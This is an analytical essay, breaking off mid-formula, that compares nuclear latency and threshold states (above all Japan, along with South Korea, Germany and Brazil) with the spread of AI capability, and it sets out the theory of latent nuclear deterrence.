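# Nuclear Latency and Threshold States as a Model for the Spread of AI Capability

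## What nuclear latency is and why it is compared with AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons. A larger number of states could build them, or once could have, but never did. Political scientists say a state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not, whether or not it intends to. Japan is the usual example.

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The number of other states that could have joined them depends on how close to a weapon a state must come to be counted. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) gives the broadest count. Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, spent years with research assistants and nuclear engineers searching for every plant that could produce bomb material,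 from laboratory to commercial scale. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries, going back to the 1940s. In his data, states with the technology far outnumbered states with the weapon in almost every year of the nuclear age.

But the figure of 33 includes states that went on to arm and some that never made more than a few grams of fissile material. Lodgaard, of the Norwegian Institute for International Affairs, gives the breakdown in a review of Fuhrmann's book, whose data run to 2012. Thirteen countries reached only partial latency, meaning that they could produce the material in laboratory quantities. Ten reached full latency, with enough capacity for at least one bomb, but did not build one. Another ten armed, one of which, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

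Another list of roughly the same length counts states that were interested in nuclear weapons, rather than states with the relevant plants. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most of those that came near stopped short or turned back. Even this list may be too long. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite, 2019) argues that so few suspected seekers got the bomb partly because a number of them had never much wanted it. Intelligence estimates at the time, and many academic studies since, took nuclear work that had other motives as a sign of weapons intent.

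### From a power industry to a weapon

A country with nuclear power stations has engineers, reactors and regulators, but it does not yet have a nuclear weapon. Fuhrmann divides the remaining work into three steps: obtaining fissile material, turning that material into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to something that can carry it.

Fissile material is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither exists in nature in usable form. Enrichment plants, most of which now use centrifuges, raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need only a few per cent of that isotope, and Levite and Dalton write that uranium enriched above 20 per cent has few legitimate peaceful uses. Plutonium forms in ordinary reactor fuel during use, and a reprocessing plant separates it out chemically. Both kinds of plant are central to nuclear latency because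 they can also serve a civilian fuel industry. A state that buys its fuel abroad and neither enriches nor reprocesses can have a nuclear power industry without a route to a bomb. Klyman and Piliero write in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the United States pursues energy agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms.

The next step, weaponization, means designing and building a device that releases its energy only on command. This takes specialised physicists and engineers, and dedicated facilities. Delivery requires an aircraft or missile that can carry the device. Fuhrmann reports wide agreement that obtaining the fissile material is by far the hardest of the three steps.

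Levite and Dalton add two requirements that are easy to overlook because they involve almost no hardware. Armed forces must learn to guard, move, command and, if necessary, use the weapons. A government that wants to stop just short of having them needs a policy for keeping the option ready, gaining political benefits from it, and fending off those who would take it away. The parts need not mature together. One state may have nearly enough fissile material but no serious warhead design, while another has missiles and designs but not enough material.

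Fissile material production is the easiest of these for outsiders to see and count. Analysts therefore tend to express a state's distance from the bomb as breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to. Building the weapon takes longer. Levite and Dalton are somewhat suspicious of the measure because it covers only one of the five things a state needs and varies with the scenario. A state working in secret, for example, would presumably go slower than one that had thrown out its inspectors. The people making the estimates can also misjudge. Experts from established nuclear powers judge by what their own countries did decades ago, and insiders can be worse. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace that was not technically feasible.

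International law leaves room for much of this. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without the bomb promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" one. The treaty does not define that phrase, and a member can withdraw on ninety days' notice. Members also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. But the agency's mandate in this area covers only fissile material and related activities, and no other standing international body has a formal mandate to monitor warhead design or delivery. Levite and Dalton argue that the gap was deliberate, because governments in the 1960s would renounce the weapon only if they could keep the option for an emergency.

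### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Latency is a broad term that covers two narrower ones. Nuclear hedging is deliberately keeping or developing the option to build nuclear weapons without exercising it. A threshold state is one that could have a first nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton place both on a single scale, from an ordinary advanced nuclear industry to warheads on missiles. They describe all the times as rough estimates.

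| Stage | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | General technical capacity, with no orientation towards weapons | More than two years |
| Nuclear hedging | A deliberate, reversible option | More than six months |
| Nuclear threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic weaponization and possible delivery vehicles | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate components for a crude first weapon, and improvised delivery | Weeks |
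| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, kept apart from each other and from their delivery vehicles | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on existing delivery platforms | None |

Levite and Dalton reserve the phrase a "screwdriver's turn" from the bomb for states that have already made the components of a weapon, as India and Pakistan had in the 1990s. In their view, such states have arguably passed the threshold, even if they haven't assembled or tested a weapon. Journalists often apply the phrase to Japan, which Fuhrmann calls a bit of an exaggeration, but by Levite and Dalton's definition it is a large one.

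Levite and Dalton define "latency" too narrowly for most of the literature. In their definition, a latent state has acquired its capacity unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, and has no plan to create a weapons option. Once it has a plan, it is hedging. Fuhrmann uses "latency" for any state that has the technology but no nuclear weapons, including states that brandish the technology. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) opens with Yugoslavia, which by 1966 had reactors and a small reprocessing facility outside Belgrade. In 1977 one of its senior generals, Ivan Kukoč, warned that if anyone attacked the country, it would arm itself with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts this as a use of latency, but by Levite and Dalton's definitions it looks like hedging at the least.

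The difference matters because the Carnegie scale measures time and intention along the same line, and a state that could build a bomb quickly may have no intention of doing so. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that everyone understands could build a bomb quickly but that few if any foreign observers suspect of trying. Levite and Dalton themselves think Japan could probably develop weapons within months, and find little public evidence of active plans. Japan therefore belongs near the threshold if judged by time, but at the top of the table, among states more than two years away, if judged by intention. Speaking at a Wilson Center workshop, Christopher Ford reasonably called latency "somewhat slippery" in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024), though he granted that states do seem to get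 some deterrent value from it.

### What the AI terms mean

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Running the finished model is a separate process called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, though serving millions of users can still occupy a great many chips.

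Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the field's closest measure of effort, although better methods can get more capability out of the same number of operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so an unchanged model can leave the frontier when somebody trains a better one.

Companies release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own machines and sell access, which they can cut off. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model without repeating the training. The developer cannot take an open-weight model back. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can prevent a model's spread after an open release, and that fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, removes the usual guardrails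 easily and cheaply.

### Why people make the comparison

The Modern War Institute essay *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how experts and officials regularly use the nuclear analogy when they discuss very advanced AI, and examines how apt it is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, for example, has proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a counterpart to the American agency that regulates nuclear plants.

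Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are also alike in depending on a scarce physical input, which is fissile material for a bomb and advanced chips for an AI model. Klyman and Piliero accept this similarity, although they think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities overall. Few states have ever been able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on an industrial scale, and in 2024 the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for building AI models.

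The idea of latency entered the AI debate as advice to Europe. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose that European states maintain "AI latency", the capacity to quickly build or adapt a sufficiently capable model if they lose access to foreign ones. They take Japan as the clearest nuclear precedent. They write about resilience and do not claim that a world with many latent AI powers would be safe.

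That further claim needs an argument, and the nuclear record suggests one:

1. Many states have been near the bomb.
2. Most of them held back, and no catastrophe followed.
3. Widely spread AI capability is relevantly similar.
4. So widely spread AI capability can be managed too.

People who know the nuclear history disagree about each premise. Whether *many* states were near the bomb depends on whether one counts Fuhrmann's 33 or the ten that reached full latency and stopped. Levite's finding about exaggerated intent also affects which states count as "near". It affects which ones "held back" too, because a government that never wanted a weapon showed no restraint by not building one.

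Disagreement over the second premise is mostly about causes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit a robust nonproliferation regime with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states. Levite and Dalton also give weight to the great powers' security guarantees to their allies. If either account is right, states held back under rules, inspections and promises of protection, and anyone applying the record to AI has to say what would replace them. Others dispute that the record is as calm as the premise implies and point to Iran, whose nuclear programme the United States and Israel bombed in 2025.

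Klyman and Piliero accept something close to the second premise. They write that the world managed to prevent the use and spread of its deadliest weapons after inventing them, but they reject the comparison with AI. Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Reactors and centrifuges are bulky and hard to move unnoticed, unlike a file. AI is also built mostly by private firms, which by their count produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. To address AI's risks, Klyman and Piliero want governments to focus on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock down development.

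People who make this argument often also predict that every advanced economy will sit permanently near an AI threshold. That prediction could be true or false regardless of the premises above. AI capability might spread to every rich country, and the nuclear record might still give no reason for comfort about it.

The forecast is also ambiguous because the threshold could be fixed or moving. A fixed threshold is a level of AI capability that stays the same as the frontier advances, such as the ability to carry out a given cyberattack. A moving threshold is defined by closeness to the current frontier. The bomb is a fixed threshold, since a 1945-type weapon would still destroy a city. A country could pass one fixed AI threshold after another by downloading open-weight models while falling further behind the leaders every year.

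On the fixed reading, Klyman and Piliero's 2024 remark that many models one generation behind the cutting edge were free to download supports the forecast. On the moving reading, even some who want Europe to keep a latent capability disagree with the forecast. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe cannot compete at the frontier because of the capital, energy and research required. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026), a brief on European technology policy, argues that the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives is widening. The word "permanently" is also in dispute. Much of a middle-sized economy's current capability runs on foreign chips or foreign models, and Brookings's *Middle power AI agency* notes that governments can restrict that access, withdraw licences and put pressure on the companies that provide it.

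## Japan and other states that could build a bomb and have not

Ward-Jackson and McBride use Japan as their model for a latent AI capability, and people who argue that near-nuclear states have been safe neighbours are likely to cite it too. Japan has plutonium, engineers and space rockets, but it also has a nuclear-armed ally that protects it, a public that dislikes nuclear weapons, and international inspectors in its plants. The strength of the comparison depends on which of these restraints kept Japan from building a bomb.

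### The decisions of the late 1960s

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, and Eisaku Satō became prime minister of Japan a few weeks later. In private he was sympathetic to a Japanese bomb. But he also wanted the United States to return Okinawa. The United States had governed the island since the war and kept nuclear weapons there, and Japanese voters did not want the weapons to remain after its return. In December 1967 Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country, commitments that became known as the Three Non-Nuclear Principles.

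Two months later Satō added the condition that Japan would observe the principles for as long as three other policies guaranteed its security: peaceful nuclear power, work for disarmament, and reliance on the American nuclear deterrent. Parliament endorsed the principles by resolution in 1971 but never made them law. Satō, who had reportedly called his own non-nuclear policy "nonsense", won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, largely for bringing Japan into the NPT.

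While Satō was making these promises in public, his government was secretly studying whether to build nuclear weapons. It commissioned a report on whether Japan could build and afford them, finished in 1968, and another on the politics, finished in 1970. The researchers advised against a bomb. They thought that American protection was enough to deter an attack, that Japan would fare terribly in any nuclear exchange because so many of its people lived in so few cities, and that a weapons programme would leave the country isolated. The study became public only in 1994.

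A less reassuring document also came to light that year, an internal paper on the future of Japanese foreign policy that a group of Foreign Ministry officials had written in 1969. The officials recommended what this report calls hedging: Japan should do without nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody interfere with it.

Japan again debated whether to build nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, during its six-year argument over ratifying the NPT, which it had signed in 1970. The debate resumed in the mid-1990s, when the treaty's members were deciding whether to extend it indefinitely, and later in response to North Korea's weapons programme, but Japan did not build a bomb in any of these periods.

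### Plutonium, Rokkasho and the inspectors

Japan has little fuel of its own, and from the 1950s its planners hoped to get more energy out of imported uranium by separating the plutonium that forms in reactors and using it as fuel. They planned to burn it in fast breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume. The prototype breeder, Monju, hardly ran, and the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. The fallback was to burn the plutonium in ordinary reactors as MOX, a fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium, but most of those reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

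The Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) puts Japan's plutonium stock at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025. Of this, 34.5 tonnes were abroad, 21.7 in the United Kingdom and 12.8 in France, where Japanese power companies had sent spent fuel for reprocessing. The other 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock alone would be enough for more than 1,200 bombs.

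That stock grew by 1.3 tonnes during 2025, all of it in MOX fuel that arrived from France for the Takahama power station. Japan separated no new plutonium that year and burned none of what it had, although its official policy since 2018 has been to reduce the total. Nine countries report their civil plutonium to the IAEA under a common set of guidelines. Among those without nuclear weapons, only Japan held tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, the latest date for which the Cabinet Office gives figures for all nine.

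The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, could make the country's plutonium stock much larger. At full capacity it would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Construction began in 1993, but the plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, has postponed completion more than two dozen times.

Japan needs American consent to reprocess spent reactor fuel. Much of the fuel in its reactors came from the United States or passed through American-supplied equipment, and the United States attaches conditions to how that material is used. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to stop Japan from opening its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, and gave way only after a long dispute. A 1988 agreement settled the matter by giving Japan advance consent, for thirty years, to reprocess at agreed plants. Few other states without nuclear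 weapons have ever had such terms. Since 2018 the agreement has had no fixed end date, and either government can terminate it with six months' notice.

IAEA inspections cover all the nuclear material in Japan. The Cabinet Office reports that in June 2026 the agency concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful activities during 2025. The agency had found no sign that Japan was diverting declared material and no sign of undeclared material or plants. The accounts list 3.2 kilograms of plutonium as "unaccounted for" in the reprocessing plants, which can result from measurement error or powder stuck to equipment. That is less than half of one bomb's worth, in a year when the plants separated no plutonium. An error of one per cent at Rokkasho's full output would come to 80 kilograms a year. Safeguards can show that Japan is not doing anything large and obvious with its plutonium, but small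 discrepancies become harder to interpret as it handles more.

### How long Japan would need

Estimates of Japan's time to a weapon run from months to several years, mostly because they assume different weapons. Levite and Dalton's "months" makes sense for a first device made quickly from plutonium Japan already has. Other outside analysts often say about a year, which leaves more time to design the explosive package, make the metal parts and fix problems. The longest well-known estimate comes from an internal Japanese government paper that the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on in December 2006. According to the paper, a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen.

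Part of this gap comes from the quality of the plutonium. Weapon designers want plutonium that is more than about 93 per cent plutonium-239. By the Cabinet Office's figures, only 67 per cent of Japan's domestic stock is plutonium-239 or the other isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. The rest gives off heat and stray neutrons, and a stray neutron can start the reaction too early and ruin the yield. This plutonium would still make a bomb of some kind, since the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. But the 2006 paper aimed for a compact, predictable warhead and assumed that Japan would first have to produce better material.

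A deterrent that could survive an attack would be an even larger undertaking. APLN's *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan*, an essay from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, stresses that a credible one would take a long time to build. Japan's islands are crowded and within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles, so it would probably have to base the weapons at sea. That would require submarines, crews, secure communications and enough warheads to keep some always on patrol.

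| Goal | Time from the decision | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A first crude device | Months | Levite and Dalton |
| A first device, with time for design and setbacks | About a year | Common among outside analysts |
| A prototype small warhead | Three to five years | Japanese government paper of 2006 |
| An arsenal that could survive an attack | Long, with no agreed figure | APLN |

Japan can be a threshold state and still be many years from having its own deterrent. If it decided to build one, the years before it was ready would be uncomfortable, because China and North Korea would know that a Japanese arsenal was coming while Japan did not yet have it.

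### Hedge or by-product

Many foreign observers believe that Japan built its fuel cycle to keep the weapons option open. The 1969 paper is their best evidence, and some politicians have since said much the same in public. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued in 2011 that Japan should keep its power reactors partly because they would allow it to make a warhead quickly, which he called a tacit deterrent. The following year parliament added national security to the aims in the country's basic law on atomic energy. The economics also look suspicious, because Japan has carried on with Rokkasho through decades of delay even though fuel made from recycled plutonium costs more than fresh uranium fuel.

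*Dynamic institutionalization*, an article on the origins of Japan's nuclear policy, argues instead that Japan never had a deliberate strategy to create a weapons option, and that institutional pressures and constraints produced its fuel cycle and have kept it going.

A Japanese government that had no interest in bombs and only wanted to keep its nuclear power stations running would have good reason to keep saying that the Rokkasho reprocessing plant was nearly finished. Aomori, the prefecture that includes Rokkasho, agreed to take the country's spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If Japan gave up reprocessing, Aomori could insist that the fuel go back to the power stations it came from. Their storage pools would fill, and the reactors would have to stop.

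Some of Japan's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with serious nuclear hedging. More than three-quarters of its plutonium is stored in two foreign countries. In 2016 it shipped about 330 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility to the United States, including some of its material best suited to weapons. A planner trying to preserve the option of building a bomb would surely have fought to keep that material. Nobody has produced evidence that Japan has worked on warheads.

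On balance, Japan's capability looks like a by-product that some officials and politicians later valued. The plans for recycling plutonium date from the 1950s, before China had a bomb, and domestic bargains are enough to explain why they survived. But hedging, as defined here, includes keeping an option as well as creating one. The 1969 paper called for Japan to keep the option, and Ishiba also wanted to keep it. The evidence does not show that either ever steered the programme.

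### What holds Japan back

The alliance with the United States is probably the main reason Japan has not built a bomb. Akiyama (2026), in *East Asia's Nuclear Drift*, writes that long-standing American guarantees made it logical for Japan and South Korea to forgo nuclear weapons, but that the assumption behind this is under growing strain. The alliance also restrains Japan because the United States is a nuclear supplier that can withdraw its consent to reprocessing.

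An APLN essay argues that the costs of a Japanese arsenal would likely outweigh the benefits unless relations with Washington broke down and the security treaty collapsed. It also calls American approval indispensable and notes that a deterrent takes so long to build that Japan might have to start well before it needed one. Latency therefore gives Japan rather poor protection against losing its ally. Japan would have good reason to build only after that loss, when it would be too late to start, and starting earlier would require approval from the ally it was preparing to lose.

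The Institute of Geoeconomics' *How should Japan respond to China's nuclear threat?* considers what would happen if Japan had a few nuclear weapons of its own and a war began. Interviews with former senior American defence officials suggest that many of them would rather answer an enemy's nuclear strike with conventional forces. If the United States would not escalate alongside Japan, a few small weapons would be of little use, and Japan would need a full range of nuclear weapons, up to strategic forces. The institute expects the cost to be enormous and to set back the modernisation of Japan's conventional forces.

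Public opinion is the barrier that foreigners usually think of first. In a 2018 survey by the think tank Genron, 11 per cent of Japanese respondents supported acquiring nuclear weapons. In a June and July 2026 poll by a body affiliated with the Japanese news agency Kyodo, 76 per cent supported upholding the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, according to a report in China's state-run *Global Times* (Li 2026, *Poll shows 76% in Japan support upholding Three Non-Nuclear Principles*).

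Japan's legal barriers to building a bomb are weaker than their reputation suggests. The NPT binds Japan, but any member can leave it. The Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 restricts nuclear work to peaceful purposes, but parliament could amend it. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi said in 1957 that the pacifist constitution did not technically prohibit nuclear weapons, and later politicians have repeated the point. The legal barriers would, however, make any move towards a bomb visible to Japan's voters and neighbours, because the government would have to change a statute, renounce a treaty and expel inspectors.

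Several of these restraints depend on conditions that could change within a few years, which limits what the Japanese case can prove about latency. Japan has been within reach of a bomb for more than half a century without building one, but an ally's nuclear weapons have protected it throughout.

### Takaichi's review

According to Kuramitsu (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set off a debate about the principles in November 2025 by declining to say whether they would stay in Japan's security documents, which her government was about to revise. On 18 December an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. *Why Japan and South Korea Won't Go Nuclear (2026)*, an article by Victor Cha and Kristi Govella of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the remark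 as a personal opinion that drew widespread criticism in Japan. The government said its policy had not changed. China's foreign ministry said the episode exposed dangerous ambitions.

In 1999 a deputy defence minister lost his job for proposing a parliamentary debate on nuclear weapons. The reaction was milder in 2025, when Taro Kono, a former defence minister, said that Japan should not shy away from discussing the pros and cons. According to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), a Chinese state agency report based on the newspaper Nikkei, the current defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has called repeatedly since July 2026 for a discussion "without taboo". The junior party in the ruling coalition wants a "realistic review" of the third principle, which keeps foreign nuclear weapons out. Takaichi had long wanted to revise it before she took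 office. On 14 October she told parliament that her government was upholding the principles, but that their wording was still open to discussion.

By November the likely outcome was a compromise in which Japan would keep all three principles but add an exception allowing nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), citing Kyodo, reports that a senior official told reporters on 10 November that the new documents should state this exception explicitly. The coalition parties began working-level talks the same day, with nuclear-powered submarines also on the agenda. The government planned to finish the documents by the end of 2026 and had announced no final text by mid-November. It was also considering deleting a reference to the principles from its arms export rules, according to UA.News'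 *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*, which cites *The Japan Times*. A former minister from Takaichi's party objected that the reference had never hindered an export and that removing it might do more harm than good.

The exception concerns American weapons and would not give Japan any of its own. The idea predates Takaichi. In March 2010 Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister in a centre-left government, told parliament that if Japan's security ever depended on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and then explain its decision to the public. American surface ships and attack submarines stopped carrying nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, so the change would have little immediate effect. Fakti.bg's *Pyongyang* reports that North Korea's state news agency called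 it a step towards a Japanese arsenal. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, since a government that wants American weapons closer in a crisis is still relying on the United States.

### South Korea, and how each country might respond to the other

South Korea secretly tried to build a bomb in the 1970s, when it feared the United States would abandon it, and stopped under American pressure. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium without telling the IAEA. It has a large nuclear power industry but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing, because its agreement with the United States never gave it the advance consent that Japan has.

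South Korean governments have complained about this for years. The country imports all its enriched uranium, and its storage pools for spent fuel are filling up. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The two governments held further talks on nuclear cooperation in Seoul in June 2026.

South Korea's energy case for enrichment is real, but it is hard to separate from the security case. Cha and Govella recall that in 2023 then-President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested South Korea could quickly acquire nuclear weapons if the North became more dangerous. The Korea Economic Institute of America's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* identifies doubts about American protection as an unstated driver of latency in both countries. An enrichment plant would give South Korea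 a route to fissile material that it now lacks, whatever the plant's official purpose.

Public support for acquiring nuclear weapons is much higher in South Korea than in Japan. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults in August 2026, 65 per cent wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30 per cent were opposed (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Even among respondents who did not think North Korea might start a war, 58 per cent were in favour. Some of them may want the weapon for status or as a general safeguard, and a calmer North Korea would not remove those reasons.

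Officials and experts are more cautious. Cha and Govella surveyed current and former officials, members of parliament, academics, think-tank experts and business executives in Japan and South Korea. The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of the Japanese either opposed their own country acquiring nuclear weapons or were unsure. Because these figures include the undecided, they overstate firm opposition. The survey closed at the end of October 2025, before the Japanese official's remark and before the debate over the principles had properly begun.

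If either Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons, support for them in the other country could rise quickly, and the CSIS experts thought this might have a larger effect than a cut in American troops. Govella (2026), in *Behind the Headlines*, finds that Japanese elites mostly oppose a bomb but might change their minds if South Korea acquired one or the United States reduced its military presence. People are not always good at predicting how they would react to hypothetical events. Still, the finding suggests that Japan and South Korea are not two separate cases of nuclear restraint, because each is restrained partly by the other's restraint.

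### How typical is Japan?

Fuhrmann's count of 33 latent countries grew out of a dataset he published with Benjamin Tkach in 2015. A country qualified if it had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, even a laboratory-scale one, at some point between 1939 and 2012. The ten that built nuclear weapons are about 30% of the list, but half of the countries whose plants could have produced enough material for a bomb.

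A rate of one in two is much less comforting, but applying it to Japan would be a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union built their first plants to make weapons, so for them latency was just a stage in building a bomb. Countries whose plants grew out of a nuclear power industry have a more encouraging record. But separating the two groups requires knowing what each government wanted, which the existence of a plant does not show.

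Germany shows that Japan's plutonium stockpile was not inevitable. German power companies also sent spent fuel to France and Britain for reprocessing, but they used up the plutonium as reactor fuel. At the end of 2024 Germany reported no separated plutonium and about 130 tonnes still in spent fuel, according to the Cabinet Office's comparison. It closed its last power reactors in 2023. Germany still has an enrichment plant, as does the Netherlands, and both belong to Urenco. The company has British, Dutch and German owners and accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's enrichment, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission. Shared ownership makes it awkward for any one partner to misuse a plant, but it did not stop the technology from leaking. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them for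 its bomb.

Brazil's nuclear latency began with a secret programme that its armed forces ran under military rule, through which they learned to enrich uranium in the 1980s. Civilian governments then ended the weapons work but kept the centrifuges. The constitution of 1988 restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's plants since the early 1990s, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. It still enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

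Poland and Finland have recently moved politically towards nuclear weapons, but they have almost none of the equipment needed to make them. In February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki said that Poland should work towards a nuclear capability within its international obligations. Poland has no operating power reactor and no enrichment plant. The following month the Finnish government proposed lifting a 1980s ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Finland runs power reactors, but it neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses fuel, and it plans to bury its spent fuel in bedrock with the plutonium still inside. Both governments are worried about Russia, and for now both would have to rely on an ally's nuclear deterrent.

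## The view that latency deters

Governments that could build a nuclear bomb have often believed that the ability alone protects them. Brazilian officials wrote in a secret National Security Council paper of 1978 that this ability increased the country's bargaining power. In 1987 the newspaper *El País* reported that Spanish officials saw theirs as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. Fuhrmann studied what leaders in ten countries thought about this and found many who agreed. Mohamed ElBaradei, whose job as head of the IAEA was to keep such capabilities peaceful, also called the capability without the weapon "the best deterrence" in 2004.

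But deterrence depends on what a country's adversaries believe. Fuhrmann gives the most detailed account of why an adversary might hold back from attacking a country that has no bomb.

### What a state can threaten without a bomb

Deterring an adversary means persuading it that it will lose more than it gains by acting. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists three requirements. The state must be able to hurt the adversary, the adversary must see some chance that it will, and the adversary must expect to be spared if it holds back. The last requirement is easy to meet for a state with a finished arsenal, because hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear attack, but harder for a state that might be about to build its first bomb.

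The mildest threat is to build nuclear weapons, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. The adversary's punishment is having to live with another nuclear power. It can no longer invade or bomb that country at an acceptable risk, it faces a new danger of accidents and false alarms, and its leaders may get the blame at home. In 1961 President Nasser of Egypt said his country would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The Shah of Iran hinted at something similar in 1974, and the American ambassador read it as a warning to Israel and Egypt.

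A state can also direct this threat at its protector. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann 2025) describes how Spain, then outside NATO, showed Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly. The implied message was that the United States should do more to defend Spain if it did not want a Spanish bomb.

A harsher threat is to build a bomb during a war and then use it, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by delayed attack. This threat is somewhat plausible because governments tend to consider using nuclear weapons only after a war has gone on for a long time and is going badly. Richard Nixon's nuclear alert over Vietnam in October 1969, for example, came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. A latent state might finish a weapon in that much time.

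This does not help a country that loses quickly. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any country without nuclear weapons today could assemble a bomb in days. Against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003, he said, latency would help only a state very close to a bomb, probably within days of one.

Finally, a state can leave its adversaries unsure whether it already has a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to make a crude bomb by the following April. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against him, worried that Iraq might already have one. Despite this worry, the coalition launched its ground attack in February 1991 and drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

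Fuhrmann expects these threats to work differently depending on whether others think the state is racing to build a bomb.

| Threat | What the adversary fears | If the state seems content without a bomb | If it seems to be racing for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| To arm | A new nuclear power | Can work | Unlikely to work, since the adversary expects the bomb anyway |
| To arm and retaliate later | A nuclear attack after a delay | Can work | Can work, but may provoke an early strike |
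| To retaliate with a bomb it may already have | An immediate nuclear attack | Unlikely to work | Can work, but may provoke an early strike |

### Why an adversary might believe it

Latent deterrence is weaker than ordinary nuclear deterrence, mainly because of the delay. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see the danger. It may expect to stop the programme with sanctions, bribes or bombs before the weapon is ready. Or it may care less about harm that is several years away, perhaps under another leader. Carrying out the threat would also be very expensive for the latent state, bring serious sanctions and badly damage its alliances, and the state can do it only once.

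Fuhrmann answers these problems with three conditions: the means to make fissile material, credible assurance of restraint, and high stakes. He argues in words, but a short formula makes it easier to see what each condition does. Take the threat to arm. Let *B* be what an adversary would gain by attacking, after subtracting the ordinary costs of fighting, and *C* the harm it would suffer from a new nuclear power. Let *d* be a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks this harm because it comes later. Then let *p* be the chance that the state arms if attacked, and *q* the chance that it arms even if left alone. The adversary has reason to hold back when

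*B* < *d* × *C* × (*p* − *q*)

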